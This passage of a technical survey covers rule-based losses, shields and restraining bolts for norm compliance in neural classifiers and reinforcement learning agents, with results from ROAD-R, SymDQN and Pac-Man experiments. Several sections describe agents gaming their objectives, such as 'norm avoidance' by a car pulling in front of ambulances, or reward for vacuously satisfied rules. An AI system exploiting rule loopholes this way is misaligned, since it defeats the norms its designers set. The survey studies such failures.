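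Sulc and Naddour correct for this with three figures. The first, coverage, is the share of triples in which the implication's condition has a truth degree above 0. The second is the average over those triples only. The third is a shuffled baseline, the same score averaged over 100 copies of the matrix in which each row's values are assigned to random targets. The copies keep each situation's self-access and its strongest link. Only a score clearly above the baseline, with enough coverage, suggests real structure.

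The table shows condition 4 for four learned relations. The jet engine relation links moments that are close together in an engine's life. The story relation gives the degree to which one sentence can follow another. A network recovered the graph from valid colourings, in which linked nodes always have different colours.

| Relation | Plain average | Coverage | Average over covered triples | Shuffled baseline |
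|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust between agents | 1.000 | 94% | 1.000 | 0.937 |
| Jet engines | 1.000 | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| Story sentences | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Recovered graph | 0.996 | 1% | 0.637 | 0.669 |

None of these relations gives good evidence of transitivity. The plain average can be very misleading, because the true graph has a plain average of 0.988 but scores 0 on the triples that test the condition. The trust matrix scores perfectly on T only because Sulc and Naddour fixed every agent's trust in itself at 1.

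The audit was more informative about symmetry. The trust matrix scored 0.687, below its baseline of 0.736, because the others stop trusting the saboteur while the saboteur still trusts them. In the warehouse, the learned relations scored 1.00 on the triples that test condition 4, above their baselines.

Even when a relation truly satisfies all five conditions, this establishes only its structure, not how much the agent knows. The conditions hold for a robot that sees every shelf and knows everything about the placement, and also for a robot that sees no shelves and knows almost nothing about it.

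### Beliefs written as formulas

A designer can derive an agent's beliefs from written formulas instead of learning them. *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent has a belief base, a list of formulas it explicitly believes. A situation is accessible if, in that situation, the agent has the same belief base and every formula in the base is true. The agent implicitly believes whatever holds in all accessible situations that also satisfy a set of background rules.

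The test is a simplified version of a classic puzzle. The agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid with two hidden monsters called wumpuses, which kill it if it enters their cell. It can smell a wumpus from an adjacent cell. The background rules state how many wumpuses there are and that every cell next to one smells, so if the agent smells nothing, it can infer that the adjacent cells are safe.

Engesser and colleagues use these beliefs in a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. The agent may enter a cell only if it implicitly believes that the cell contains no wumpus. Before each move, an algorithm checks this by logical deduction, and ordinary reinforcement learning then chooses among the permitted moves. Across ten training runs, the shielded agent never ran into a wumpus and had the best balance of successes and deaths, but it took longer routes to the goal.

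This protection depends on the written rules and the observations, not on training. If a wumpus had no smell, the agent would falsely believe the neighbouring cells were safe, and the shield would let it enter them. The method also requires the relevant facts to be listed in advance, and its efficient version can't nest implicit beliefs, so it couldn't determine what Anne implicitly believes about Bob's implicit beliefs. The experiment used one agent, whose actions had predictable effects.

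The two approaches handle missing information differently. An agent with an empty belief base believes only what follows from the background rules, so the shield blocks any cell that those rules don't prove safe. In the warehouse's free matrix, a robot in an unreported placement appears to know everything, so a shield that relied on this matrix would allow every move.

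## Rules inside an acting agent

A violation loss can train a policy only if a gradient flows from the rule back to the policy's parameters. This path is short for an image classifier because the rule depends only on the network's outputs. A rule for a car may also depend on what happens after the car acts, such as whether it is stopped in a crosswalk ten seconds later. That outcome depends on traffic, physics and other drivers, and the training software usually can't compute gradients through any of them.

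Researchers often train acting agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximise its return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates these Q-values, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest one.

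### Four places for a rule

The designer can put a rule into the loss, the reward, the choice between actions, or a check before the action runs.

| Entry point | What the rule supplies | Where the gradient flows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on action probabilities | A violation loss | Through the formula into the policy |
| Penalty in the reward | A number after each action | Into the policy, but not through the rule |
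| Recommendation | A factor for each action's score | Into the rule's weights only if the designer trains them |
| Filter | "Allow" or "block" | Nowhere |

The red-light loss, max(0, red + move − 1), belongs in the first row. It can cover only what the formula computes from the current observation and the policy's outputs.

A penalty in the reward removes this limit, because neither the rule nor the environment needs a slope. Suppose that at a red light the agent moves with probability m, gains 1 for crossing and loses c for breaking the rule. Its expected reward is m(1 − c), with slope 1 − c in m. Training can estimate this slope from trials alone by multiplying the reward of each sampled action by the slope of the logarithm of its probability. The result is (1 − c)/m when the agent moves and 0 when it stays. Since it moves with probability m, the average is 1 − c. The penalty can therefore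 be all-or-nothing, and the flat regions of the Łukasiewicz connectives no longer matter. But the agent has to break the rule to learn about the penalty, so this training should be done in a simulator.

A filter blocks actions without changing the policy that proposes them. Unless the designer also penalises blocked proposals, the policy may keep making them, and the agent will carry them out if someone removes the filter.

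### Rule losses in Q-learning

*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) compared adding a rule to the training loss with filtering the agent's moves. The agent moves on a 5×5 grid and eats the shapes it meets. A cross gives 1 point, a circle −1 and a square 0. Extra modules recognise the shapes and predict the immediate reward of each move. The rule requires that if one move has a higher predicted reward than another, it also has a higher Q-value. Violations of the rule add to a loss whose gradient is used to train the Q-network. The filter operates only after training and blocks moves whose predicted reward is well below the best available.

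| Version, after 250 rounds of training | Share of the possible score | Share of circles eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-network | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| With shape recognition and reward prediction | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| The same, with the rule in the loss | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the filter | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| The same, with both | 0.59 | 0.00 |

The rule made the agent more careful but worse at the game. Amador and Gierasimczuk suggest this is because an agent may have to eat through a thin wall of circles to reach many crosses, which a rule about immediate rewards discourages. Their loss counts only the pairs of moves that meet the rule's condition, so the many vacuously true pairs can't hide violations of the rule.

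SymDQN uses logic tensor networks with product connectives, so it isn't evidence about Łukasiewicz losses. Badreddine and Spranger had already used logic tensor networks in 2019 to transfer knowledge between reinforcement learning tasks, as *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) mentions. In their work, the logic trained a separate module beforehand and did not act on the policy.

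There is almost no evidence on Łukasiewicz losses in acting agents. No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to train a policy with such a loss and then count how often the agent breaks a norm over many steps. Flinkow and colleagues came closest by training a drone controller with a Łukasiewicz loss, but they tested its outputs one at a time rather than over whole flights.

### Losses on whole trajectories

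Many norms concern a sequence of actions. Linear temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Łukasiewicz connectives handle long sequences badly. "Always" becomes a long conjunction, whose value is usually 0, and "eventually" becomes a long disjunction, whose value is usually 1. In both cases the gradient is then zero. If "at the goal" has truth degree 0.1 at each of ten moments, the degrees add up to 1, so "eventually at the goal" counts as fully true although the agent never came near the goal.

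*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities and an automaton instead. An automaton reads a trajectory step by step and stores only the information needed to check the rule. For "reach a goal and never touch a bomb", it needs three states: travelling, arrived and failed. If each step has probability 0.2 of reaching the goal and 0.1 of hitting a bomb, the probability of "arrived" is 0.2 after one step and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34 after two. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "arrived" at the end of the trajectory.

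The policies are transformers, which continue a recorded trajectory much as a language model continues a text. During training they generate whole trajectories, using a smoothed form of random sampling that lets gradients pass through. The gradients flow through the model's predictions, never through the real environment. If the model wrongly predicts a clear path, the loss can be low even though the real agent walks into a bomb.

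Ansarifard and colleagues gave the rule a weight of α and the recorded data a weight of 1 − α. Without the rule, one of their two architectures, the Decision Transformer, hit a bomb in every episode, and it still did so with α as high as 0.4. At 0.6 it avoided every bomb but never reached a goal. At 0.8 it reached a goal safely every time. Both of these last two policies fully satisfy the rule "never touch a bomb", so the satisfaction rate alone can't distinguish the useless one from the useful one.

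The other architecture, the Trajectory Transformer, improved much less. Its satisfaction of the bomb rule rose from 0.353 to 0.499, and of the combined rule from 0.018 to 0.047. Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. Their experiments used one small grid and three runs per setting.

According to *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), Innes and Ramamoorthy had already shown in 2020 that a path-planning network can learn to satisfy some temporal-logic constraints when they are built into its loss.

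### A shield and a guide in a text game

Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, brought IBM's logical neural networks into action selection, as a filter and as a recommendation. Their agent plays Coin-collector, a text game in which it searches connected rooms for a coin. A parser turns sentences such as "There is an unguarded exit to the west" into propositions such as "found west room". The network contains nine rules. Two of them concern the east, and the other three directions have the same pair:

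- If the agent has not visited all connected rooms and there is no coin in the east room, do not go east.
- If the agent has found the east room, go east.

The ninth rule is to take the coin when the agent finds it. The exception for "visited all connected rooms" lets the agent turn back at a dead end.

With the shield, an ordinary Q-network proposes an action, and the software sets the corresponding proposition to true. Suppose the action is "go east" and the agent has information that there is no coin there. The proposal raises the lower truth bound L of "go east" to 1, while the prohibition lowers the upper bound U to 0. The contradiction score sums max(0, L − U) over the neurons connected to the action, and here one contradictory neuron contributes 1. The shield then rejects the action and takes the Q-network's next candidate.

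In the published definition of this test, an action is safe if its contradiction score is at least a threshold α, and unsafe if the score is lower. The inequality appears to be reversed, because later in the same paper the shield prohibits actions with a high contradiction value. The experiments used α = 1, which could let some conflicting actions through even with the inequality corrected. For example, if the parser gave "no coin in east room" a truth degree of 0.9, a single contradictory neuron would contribute only 0.9, and the shield would allow the action.

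The guide gives every action a value, which is the midpoint of its truth bounds minus its contradiction score. It then converts these values into probabilities with a softmax. The agent multiplies each action's probability by its Q-value and chooses the action with the highest product. When it explores at random, it samples an action according to the guide's probabilities. The table shows an example with three possible actions and counts only contradictions at each action's own neuron.

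| Action | Bounds | Contradiction | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go east: exit found, room not visited | [1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Go north: no exit found | [0, 1] | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Go west: exit found, no coin there | [1, 0] | 1 | −0.5 | 0.12 |

A high enough Q-value can outweigh the guide. The agent chooses "go west" over "go east" if the Q-value of "go west" is more than about 4.5 times as high. The multiplication also fails when Q-values are negative. If all three are −1, the products are −0.55, −0.33 and −0.12, so the agent picks the action with the lowest guide value. This is unlikely in Coin-collector, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a driving agent whose reward includes penalties could easily have negative Q-values.

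Kimura and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final scores. The guide learned fastest, followed by the shield and then the Q-network without rules. The guide has an advantage because it advises at every step, while the shield intervenes only when a proposed action conflicts with the rules.

These curves measure how quickly the agent learned to find the coin. The paper does not report how often the agent took forbidden actions, and the rules describe an efficient search, not a norm. Returning to an empty room wastes a move but harms nobody. The experiment therefore shows that correct advice speeds up learning, which is weak evidence that a logical neural network can keep an agent from violating its duties.

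*LOA* (Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents the group's demonstration tool, which displays the active rules for each move. After the agent goes north, a simple rule set recommends both the new exit to the east and the way back south. A fuller rule set removes "go south" through a contradiction. The tool makes the reasoning visible but adds no measurements of compliance.

### Policies built from logical neurons

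*Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (Kimura, Ono and colleagues, 2021) uses a logical neural network as the policy itself. Its inputs are 26 facts, such as whether the agent has found or visited a direction. A layer of "and" neurons combines them, and an "or" neuron joins the results into a score for each action. The reward trains the weights, so the gradient changes the rules themselves. The network treats north, south, east and west as members of one class, so it learns one rule for "go x" instead of four.

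All methods were trained on 50 small games. The table gives the average reward on 50 unseen games of various sizes, where 1 means the agent always found the coin.

| Policy | Medium, round 100 | Medium, round 2,000 | Hard, round 100 | Hard, round 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network reading the text | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Neural logic machine, an earlier hybrid | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
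| Ordinary network reading the 26 facts | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Logical neural network | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Most of the final improvement comes from the facts, since an ordinary network given the same facts performs almost as well as the logical one by the end. The logical network's advantages are speed and readable rules. On the medium games, it learned to take an exit it had found but had neither visited nor come from, and to go back the way it came once it had visited everything else.

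These rules describe what earned reward. If breaking a norm had earned reward, the network would have learned a rule for breaking it, which a designer could at least have read. In later work in this direction, *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns a separate weighted conjunction for each action in text games and uses it to compute the action's probability. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (2024) starts from deliberately overgeneral rule templates and discards irrelevant conditions during training.

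### Why rewarding compliance fails

The largest body of results on agents that follow written norms encodes the norms in the reward, without Łukasiewicz connectives. It builds on the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal logic formulas, each with an extra reward that the agent earns by satisfying the formula.

Conditional norms cause problems when an agent is rewarded for satisfying them. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. The implication is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so the agent can collect the reward by staying somewhere empty.

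Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), show with a small calculation that no choice of reward may work. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item sold at a market. Cutting wood is forbidden, and the merchant earns r points for every step without a violation. The merchant is in a dangerous area and could also stay there until the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9:

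- Obeying the norm is better than cutting wood only if r is above 103.1.
- Going to the market is better than staying in the dangerous area only if r is below 60.0.

If the designer instead subtracts r points for each violation, the agent earns nothing extra by staying put. The first condition is unchanged and the second no longer applies, so any r above 103.1 works.

The same choice arises with truth degrees, where a designer can reward a rule's truth degree or penalize its violation loss, which is 1 minus the truth degree. The two rewards differ by exactly 1 at each step. This constant doesn't affect the gradient of a loss on a fixed dataset. But an agent that is rewarded for the truth degree and can prolong an episode receives the extra 1 at every added step, so the designer should subtract the violation loss from the reward instead of adding the truth degree.

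### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues call their version a normative restraining bolt. Each norm has a punishment and a formula that describes its violation. For the norm "if β, then α is obligatory", the formula is "eventually, β holds and α does not". For a duty with a deadline, the formula uses "until". If a merchant must reach the market before sunset, for example, the formula describes a merchant who was at home and had still not reached the market when the sun went down.

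For each formula, an automaton tracks the episode and triggers the punishment when the violation occurs. It then resets, so a second violation is punished as heavily as the first. The agent receives the automaton's state along with the situation, so it can distinguish, for example, whether a deadline is still running. No gradient passes through the automaton.

In their tests, the merchant learned three kinds of norm:

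- With a punishment of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender the goods when attacked there, the merchant surrendered them in an area it had to cross and avoided a second area.
- With a punishment of 100 for cutting wood and a matching bonus of 100 when it carried none, the merchant cut wood exactly once. The bonus cancels the punishment and so acts as a permission.
- With a punishment of 50 for reaching the market after sunset, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route.

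Other researchers also turn rules into costs. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) penalises actions that conflict with a set of norms. This requires logical reasoning during training, whereas the automata only look up their next state. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses temporal-logic monitors that output a separate cost for each rule.

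### Deriving punishments from a ranking

Neufeld and colleagues chose these punishments by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) derived them from a ranking of the norms. The method treats the merchant's income and each norm as separate objectives. An algorithm computes every policy that is best for some combination of punishments. It then selects the one with the fewest violations of the top norm, breaking ties by violations of the next norm. A linear program then finds the smallest punishments under which this policy beats all the others.

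In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. The derived punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant crossed that area but avoided a second one, even though it offered more resources. The more important norm has the smaller punishment, probably because reaching the market also brings income. A punishment only has to outweigh what the agent gains from the violation, so its size doesn't measure the norm's importance.

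The derived punishments for the norms about danger and surrender were 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the hand-picked 5 and 120. A designer can also suspend a norm without retraining, because the agent learns separate Q-values for each norm. In another test, a permission to cut wood came into force after 15 steps, and the merchant waited for it.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under the derived punishments respects the ranking. The theorem concerns the discounted number of violations, so with a discount factor of 0.9, postponing a violation by 20 steps removes 88 percent of its weight. It applies to a trained agent only if training finds an optimal policy. The computation for two norms on the merchant's small map took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

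### Deep networks and conflicting norms

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extended the method to neural networks that play Pac-Man. They used deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains action probabilities directly and limits how much each update can change them. Pac-Man earns points for eating food pellets and 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. One norm forbids eating ghosts, and another requires eating one before the score reaches 100. The table shows per-game averages over 20 policies, with 10,000 games per policy.

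| Norms in force | Method | "Eat no ghost" violated | "Eat one early" violated | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Q-network | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghost | Q-network | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghost | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat one early | Q-network | – | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Eat one early | PPO | – | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
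| Both | Q-network | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |

When both norms apply and the duty to eat ranks higher, the best possible agent eats exactly one ghost per game. PPO came close, while the Q-network often did neither and lost most games. When the agent also had to pause for one turn after eating a ghost, PPO violated that duty only 0.003 times per game on average.

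Even in the easiest case, the PPO agent broke the prohibition about once in 200 games despite the punishment. Two earlier methods, which plan with a model of the environment, averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game.

The agents had more difficulty when they saw only images of the game. A Q-network still learned to eat no ghosts. When the norms permitted eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, it committed 0.10 violations per game, because frightened ghosts have similar pale colours. Training from images failed with the two conflicting norms because the punishment for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity. In all these experiments, the simulator supplied the facts needed to determine whether a violation had occurred. A real car would have to recognise those facts itself, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that recognition errors would cause unjustified punishments and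 leave some violations unpunished.

They also gave up the strict ranking. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They score each policy by its reward and its compliance, with each rank counting ten times as much as the one below. A large improvement on a minor norm can then outweigh a tiny deterioration on a major one. In Pac-Man, raising the factor above ten slightly improved compliance with the higher norm but greatly reduced compliance with the lower one.

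An automatic search tried 100 combinations of punishments between 50 and 5,000 and trained five policies for each. The longest training run for one policy takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search can take about 2,500 core-hours. The 2025 guarantee doesn't apply to this search, because the search samples policies instead of computing all the optimal ones.

### Learned norms and exceptions

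All these methods start from written norms, whereas the system in *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns norms from expert drivers. A Q-network explores a traffic simulator until it gives the highest value to an action that the experts never take. A second program, which learns logical rules from examples, generalises this case into a readable rule, such as "entering a junction on red is invalid". The reward then includes a penalty for breaking the rule, and the cycle repeats.

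Newer rules carry larger penalties, which lets the system learn exceptions. The car first learns to stay on the road. Later demonstrations include a pothole that experts avoid by leaving the road. The new rule against driving into the pothole outweighs the old one, so the car leaves the road, passes the pothole and returns. A hard constraint to stay on the road would have left the car stuck. But recency is generally a poor guide to importance. A minor rule of courtesy would get the largest penalty if the system learned it last. Deane and Ray's three-page paper illustrates the behaviour but doesn't report how often the car breaks its norms.

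Exceptions also give an acting agent a new way to satisfy a norm vacuously. Unlike a classifier, which can make a rule's condition false only in its outputs, an agent can make it false in the world. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for deliberately triggering an exception to reach a goal without breaking the norm. For example, if the red-light rule doesn't apply when an ambulance is behind the car, a self-driving car could learn to pull in front of ambulances to save time. Its violation loss would be zero even though its detector correctly identified both the light and the ambulance.

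## What a low violation loss shows about behaviour

The car that pulls in front of ambulances to get through red lights has a violation loss of zero. Few networks will find a trick this elaborate, but a low loss leaves room for much simpler failures. Software computes the loss from truth degrees and usually averages it over many situations, whereas compliance depends on what the car does on the road. To infer compliance from a low loss, a designer has to assume that:

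- the agent's decisions keep the rule whenever its truth degrees do
- a low average means a low loss in each situation, including new ones
- the network satisfies the rule in the way the designer intended
- the predicates describe the world correctly.

Each of these assumptions can fail even when the measured loss is exactly zero.

### From truth degrees to decisions

A detector usually counts a label as present if its score is above a threshold of 0.5. If the rule "A or B" has zero Łukasiewicz loss, the scores a and b add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The decisions then satisfy the rule, except possibly when a score is exactly 0.5. For example, "not both red and green" has zero loss when both scores are 0.5. Giunchiglia and colleagues count a label as present only if its score is above the threshold, so neither label counts as present and the rule is satisfied.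 Stoian and colleagues also count a label whose score equals the threshold, so both count as present and the rule is broken.

When a rule is a disjunction of three parts, zero loss guarantees only that at least one part has a truth degree of 1/3 or more. For example, the rule "not all of A, B and C" has zero loss when A, B and C each score 0.6. Each negated part then has a truth degree of 0.4, and their sum of 1.2 is capped at 1. But all three scores are above 0.5, so thresholding at 0.5 makes A, B and C all true, which breaks the rule.

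Some of the ROAD-R rules have this problem. One allows only traffic lights to show red, and it joins three parts with "or": "not red", "a traffic light for the car's own lane" and "another traffic light". If "red" scores 0.6 and each kind of traffic light scores 0.3, the truth degree is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, so the loss is zero. After thresholding, the output contains a red signal but no traffic light. Another rule requires every box to contain at least one of ten kinds of road user or traffic light. Its loss is zero when all ten scores are 0.1, but thresholding then removes all ten labels.

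With other connectives, breaking an "or" rule gives a minimum loss above zero, because a thresholded decision breaks the rule only if every part has a truth degree of at most 0.5. The table shows how low the loss must be to rule out a violation, ignoring scores of exactly 0.5.

| Parts joined by "or" | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | exactly 0 | below 0.25 | below 0.5 |
| 3 | no value is low enough | below 0.125 | below 0.5 |
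| 10 | no value is low enough | below about 0.001 | below 0.5 |

Even for a rule with two parts, a smaller Łukasiewicz loss doesn't mean better compliance. If "red" and "green" are both 0.51, the loss is 0.02 and the decision breaks the rule. If "red" is 1 and "green" is 0.49, the loss is 0.49 and the decision keeps the rule.

A designer can avoid this by writing the threshold into the rule. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the statement "the score of A is at most 0.5" has a loss of max(0, a − 0.5), where a is that score. After training has settled, the loss of an "or" statement is the smallest loss among its parts, and the loss of an "and" statement is the largest. "Not all of A, B and C" then has a loss of 0.1 when each score is 0.6. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, and that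 a rule never has a lower loss than another rule it implies. They consider the second property important because training rarely brings the loss to zero.

Thresholding can also discard information that a decision needs. Sulc tested this with seventeen code reviewers (sixteen language models and one automatic test run), which judged 328 proposed program changes, half of which contained a bug. For each reviewer, a network learned the degree to which each report was possible when a change was correct and when it had each of six kinds of bug. The system rounded these degrees to yes or no and approved a change only if "correct" was the only explanation left.

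The system decided 86.7 percent of the cases correctly, while approving every change that passed the automatic tests was right in 93.6 percent. All the system's mistakes came from the rounding. For example, if a reviewer gave a particular bug report on 9 percent of correct changes, the rounding made the system treat that report as impossible for a correct change, so a single false alarm permanently ruled out the possibility that the change was correct.

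### From truth degrees to probabilities

If an agent draws its action at random, the designer needs to know the chance of a violation. If the truth values of "red" and "move" are probabilities, the probability bounds from logical neural networks also apply to "red and move". The Łukasiewicz loss is then the smallest possible chance of a violation, the Gödel loss is the largest, and the product loss is the chance if "red" and "move" are independent.

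| "Red" | "Move" | Łukasiewicz: smallest chance | Product: chance if independent | Gödel: largest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the light is red half the time and the car moves half the time. If the car moves only when the light isn't red, it never breaks the rule. If it moves only when the light is red, it breaks the rule half the time. The Łukasiewicz loss is zero in both cases.

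The product of the two values gives the correct probability of a violation if two conditions hold. First, the policy must see the light only through the detector and draw its action at random, so that the action is independent of the true colour given the detector's output. Second, the detector must be calibrated, meaning that the light is red in half of the cases where the detector gives 0.5. A car with both values at 0.5 then breaks the rule a quarter of the time, although its Łukasiewicz loss is zero. If the policy has its own camera, it may pick up information that the detector misses, and the probability can then lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

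When the condition is certain, as in the last row, all three losses equal "move", the chance of a violation. The loss is therefore much easier to interpret in tests where a simulator supplies the colour of the light.

A small chance of a violation at each step can add up to a large chance over a whole drive. If the chance is 1 percent per step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To keep the chance over those 100 steps below 1 percent, the chance per step has to be about 0.01 percent or less. Violations that share a cause, such as low sun in the camera, tend to cluster, so for the same chance per step, fewer drives have any violations, but those drives have several.

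The Łukasiewicz "and" is too optimistic about a single violation, but its value for a whole drive is a lower bound on the probability of no violations, however the steps depend on each other. That value, the truth degree of "the car obeys at every step", is 1 minus the sum of the violation probabilities at each step, cut off at 0. With a 0.01 percent chance of violation at each of 100 steps, at least 99 percent of drives are free of violations. With a 1 percent chance per step, the bound is too cautious to give any information, because it falls to 0 although 37 percent of drives would be free of violations if the steps were independent.

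### From the average to every situation

Suppose a car has an average violation loss of 0.01 over 1,000 test situations, so its losses add up to 10. A simulator supplies the colour of the light, which is red in 50 of the situations, and the car takes whichever action has the higher probability. A violation requires "move" to be above 0.5 at a red light, which adds more than 0.5 to the total, so there are fewer than 20 violations. That is less than 2 percent of all situations, but 19 violations would be 38 percent of the red lights. If the designer averages only over red lights, the loss is 0.2.

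Averaging the loss over rules can hide violations even more. A prediction that completely breaks two of the 243 ROAD-R rules and satisfies the rest has an average loss of 2/243, or 0.008. A network can therefore satisfy its rules to an average degree of 99.2 percent and still break two rules in every prediction.

The number of tests also limits what a designer can conclude. If an agent passes n independent tests without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate p. After 300 red lights without a violation, the rate could still be 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 red lights without a violation.

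This calculation applies only to new situations that arise in the same way as the test situations. Khan and colleagues trained a detector on video from Oxford and tested it on video from American cities. It scored 24.1 for detecting road users in Oxford and 5.3 in the American videos. The American footage is harder, but a detector trained on it scored 15.4 there, so much of the drop came from the change of place. These scores measure detection rather than rule violations, but a rule about road users depends on detecting them.

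### Violation rates in ROAD-R

The ROAD-R study is one of the few on rule-based losses that count how often the trained network breaks the rules. Its 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which the 243 rules permit 4,985,868. Most of the rules (214) state that two labels can't occur together.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six networks without the rules. More than 90 percent of the networks' predictions broke a rule at every decision threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the share reached 99 percent at 0.9. A typical prediction broke about two rules. All six networks sometimes reported a traffic light that was both red and green. More accurate networks didn't always break fewer rules. For example, the RCGRU network had a higher detection score than C2D but broke more rules per prediction.

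Many of these violations seem to have been missing labels rather than contradictory ones, which may make them less alarming. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, one requiring every box to contain some road user or traffic light, and the other requiring anything other than a traffic light to have a location. Raising the threshold removes labels, and the share of violations was highest at the highest threshold.

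The team then added a violation loss with each of the three main t-norms, but none significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. For RCLSTM, one of the six networks, at least 90 percent of predictions still broke a rule with each t-norm. Only correcting the network's output in a separate step removed the violations. The table gives the detection scores out of 100.

| Network | No rules | Product loss | Gödel loss | Łukasiewicz loss | Correction only | Łukasiewicz loss and correction |
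|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.90 | 27.97 | 27.57 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 30.79 | 29.98 | 31.03 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 30.67 | 29.57 | 31.78 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 30.48 | 30.88 | 31.63 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 30.31 | 30.24 | 31.02 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.54 | 28.91 | 28.47 | 28.86 | 28.56 |
| Predictions that break a rule | over 90% | no significant reduction | no significant reduction | no significant reduction | 0% | 0% |

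The correction step replaces each forbidden combination of labels with the permitted combination that incurs the smallest penalty. The penalty for changing a label is larger if the network is usually accurate on that label and is confident about it in this case. A simpler version, which changed as few labels as possible, lowered the score of every network.

The Łukasiewicz loss raised the accuracy scores of four networks by 0.9 to 1.4 points without making the networks noticeably more compliant. The higher accuracy shows that they learned something from the rules.

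This has several possible explanations. The team tried penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100, and the largest weight never gave the best detection scores. The Łukasiewicz loss is also zero when ten labels each score 0.1, which leaves the box with no label after thresholding. That second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the Gödel loss requires one high score and worked no better.

A conflict between the two losses probably contributed too. The version of the loss that Stoian and colleagues describe applies every rule to each of the tens of thousands of candidate boxes in a frame, but the Oxford videos show an average of five road users per frame, according to Khan and colleagues. For most boxes, the task loss therefore pushes every label towards 0, while the rules require the box to contain something.

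Both later studies used detection scores to measure the effect of the rule loss. Khan and colleagues also say that the loss reduces the risk of predictions violating safety requirements. The ROAD-R results are good reason to doubt this unless someone counts the violations.

### Satisfying a rule by making its condition false

A network that never breaks a rule may still have learned nothing useful from it. Li and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with labels for every digit except 6. In place of the missing labels, they gave it the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6". The intended solution makes both parts true for every 6. With the DL2 loss, the network instead learned to classify no upside-down image as a 9, not even an upside-down 6, so the rule held vacuously for every image.

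They call this shortcut satisfaction. Their remedy gives each way of satisfying a rule its own weight. If P is the condition and Q the conclusion, the loss for "not P, or Q" is

τ₁ × cost of "not P" + τ₂ × cost of "Q"

The weights τ₁ and τ₂ add up to 1, and training adjusts them together with the network. For images of sixes, the weights gradually moved to the intended values, and the network reached 98.8 percent accuracy, about the same as when it was trained with all the labels.

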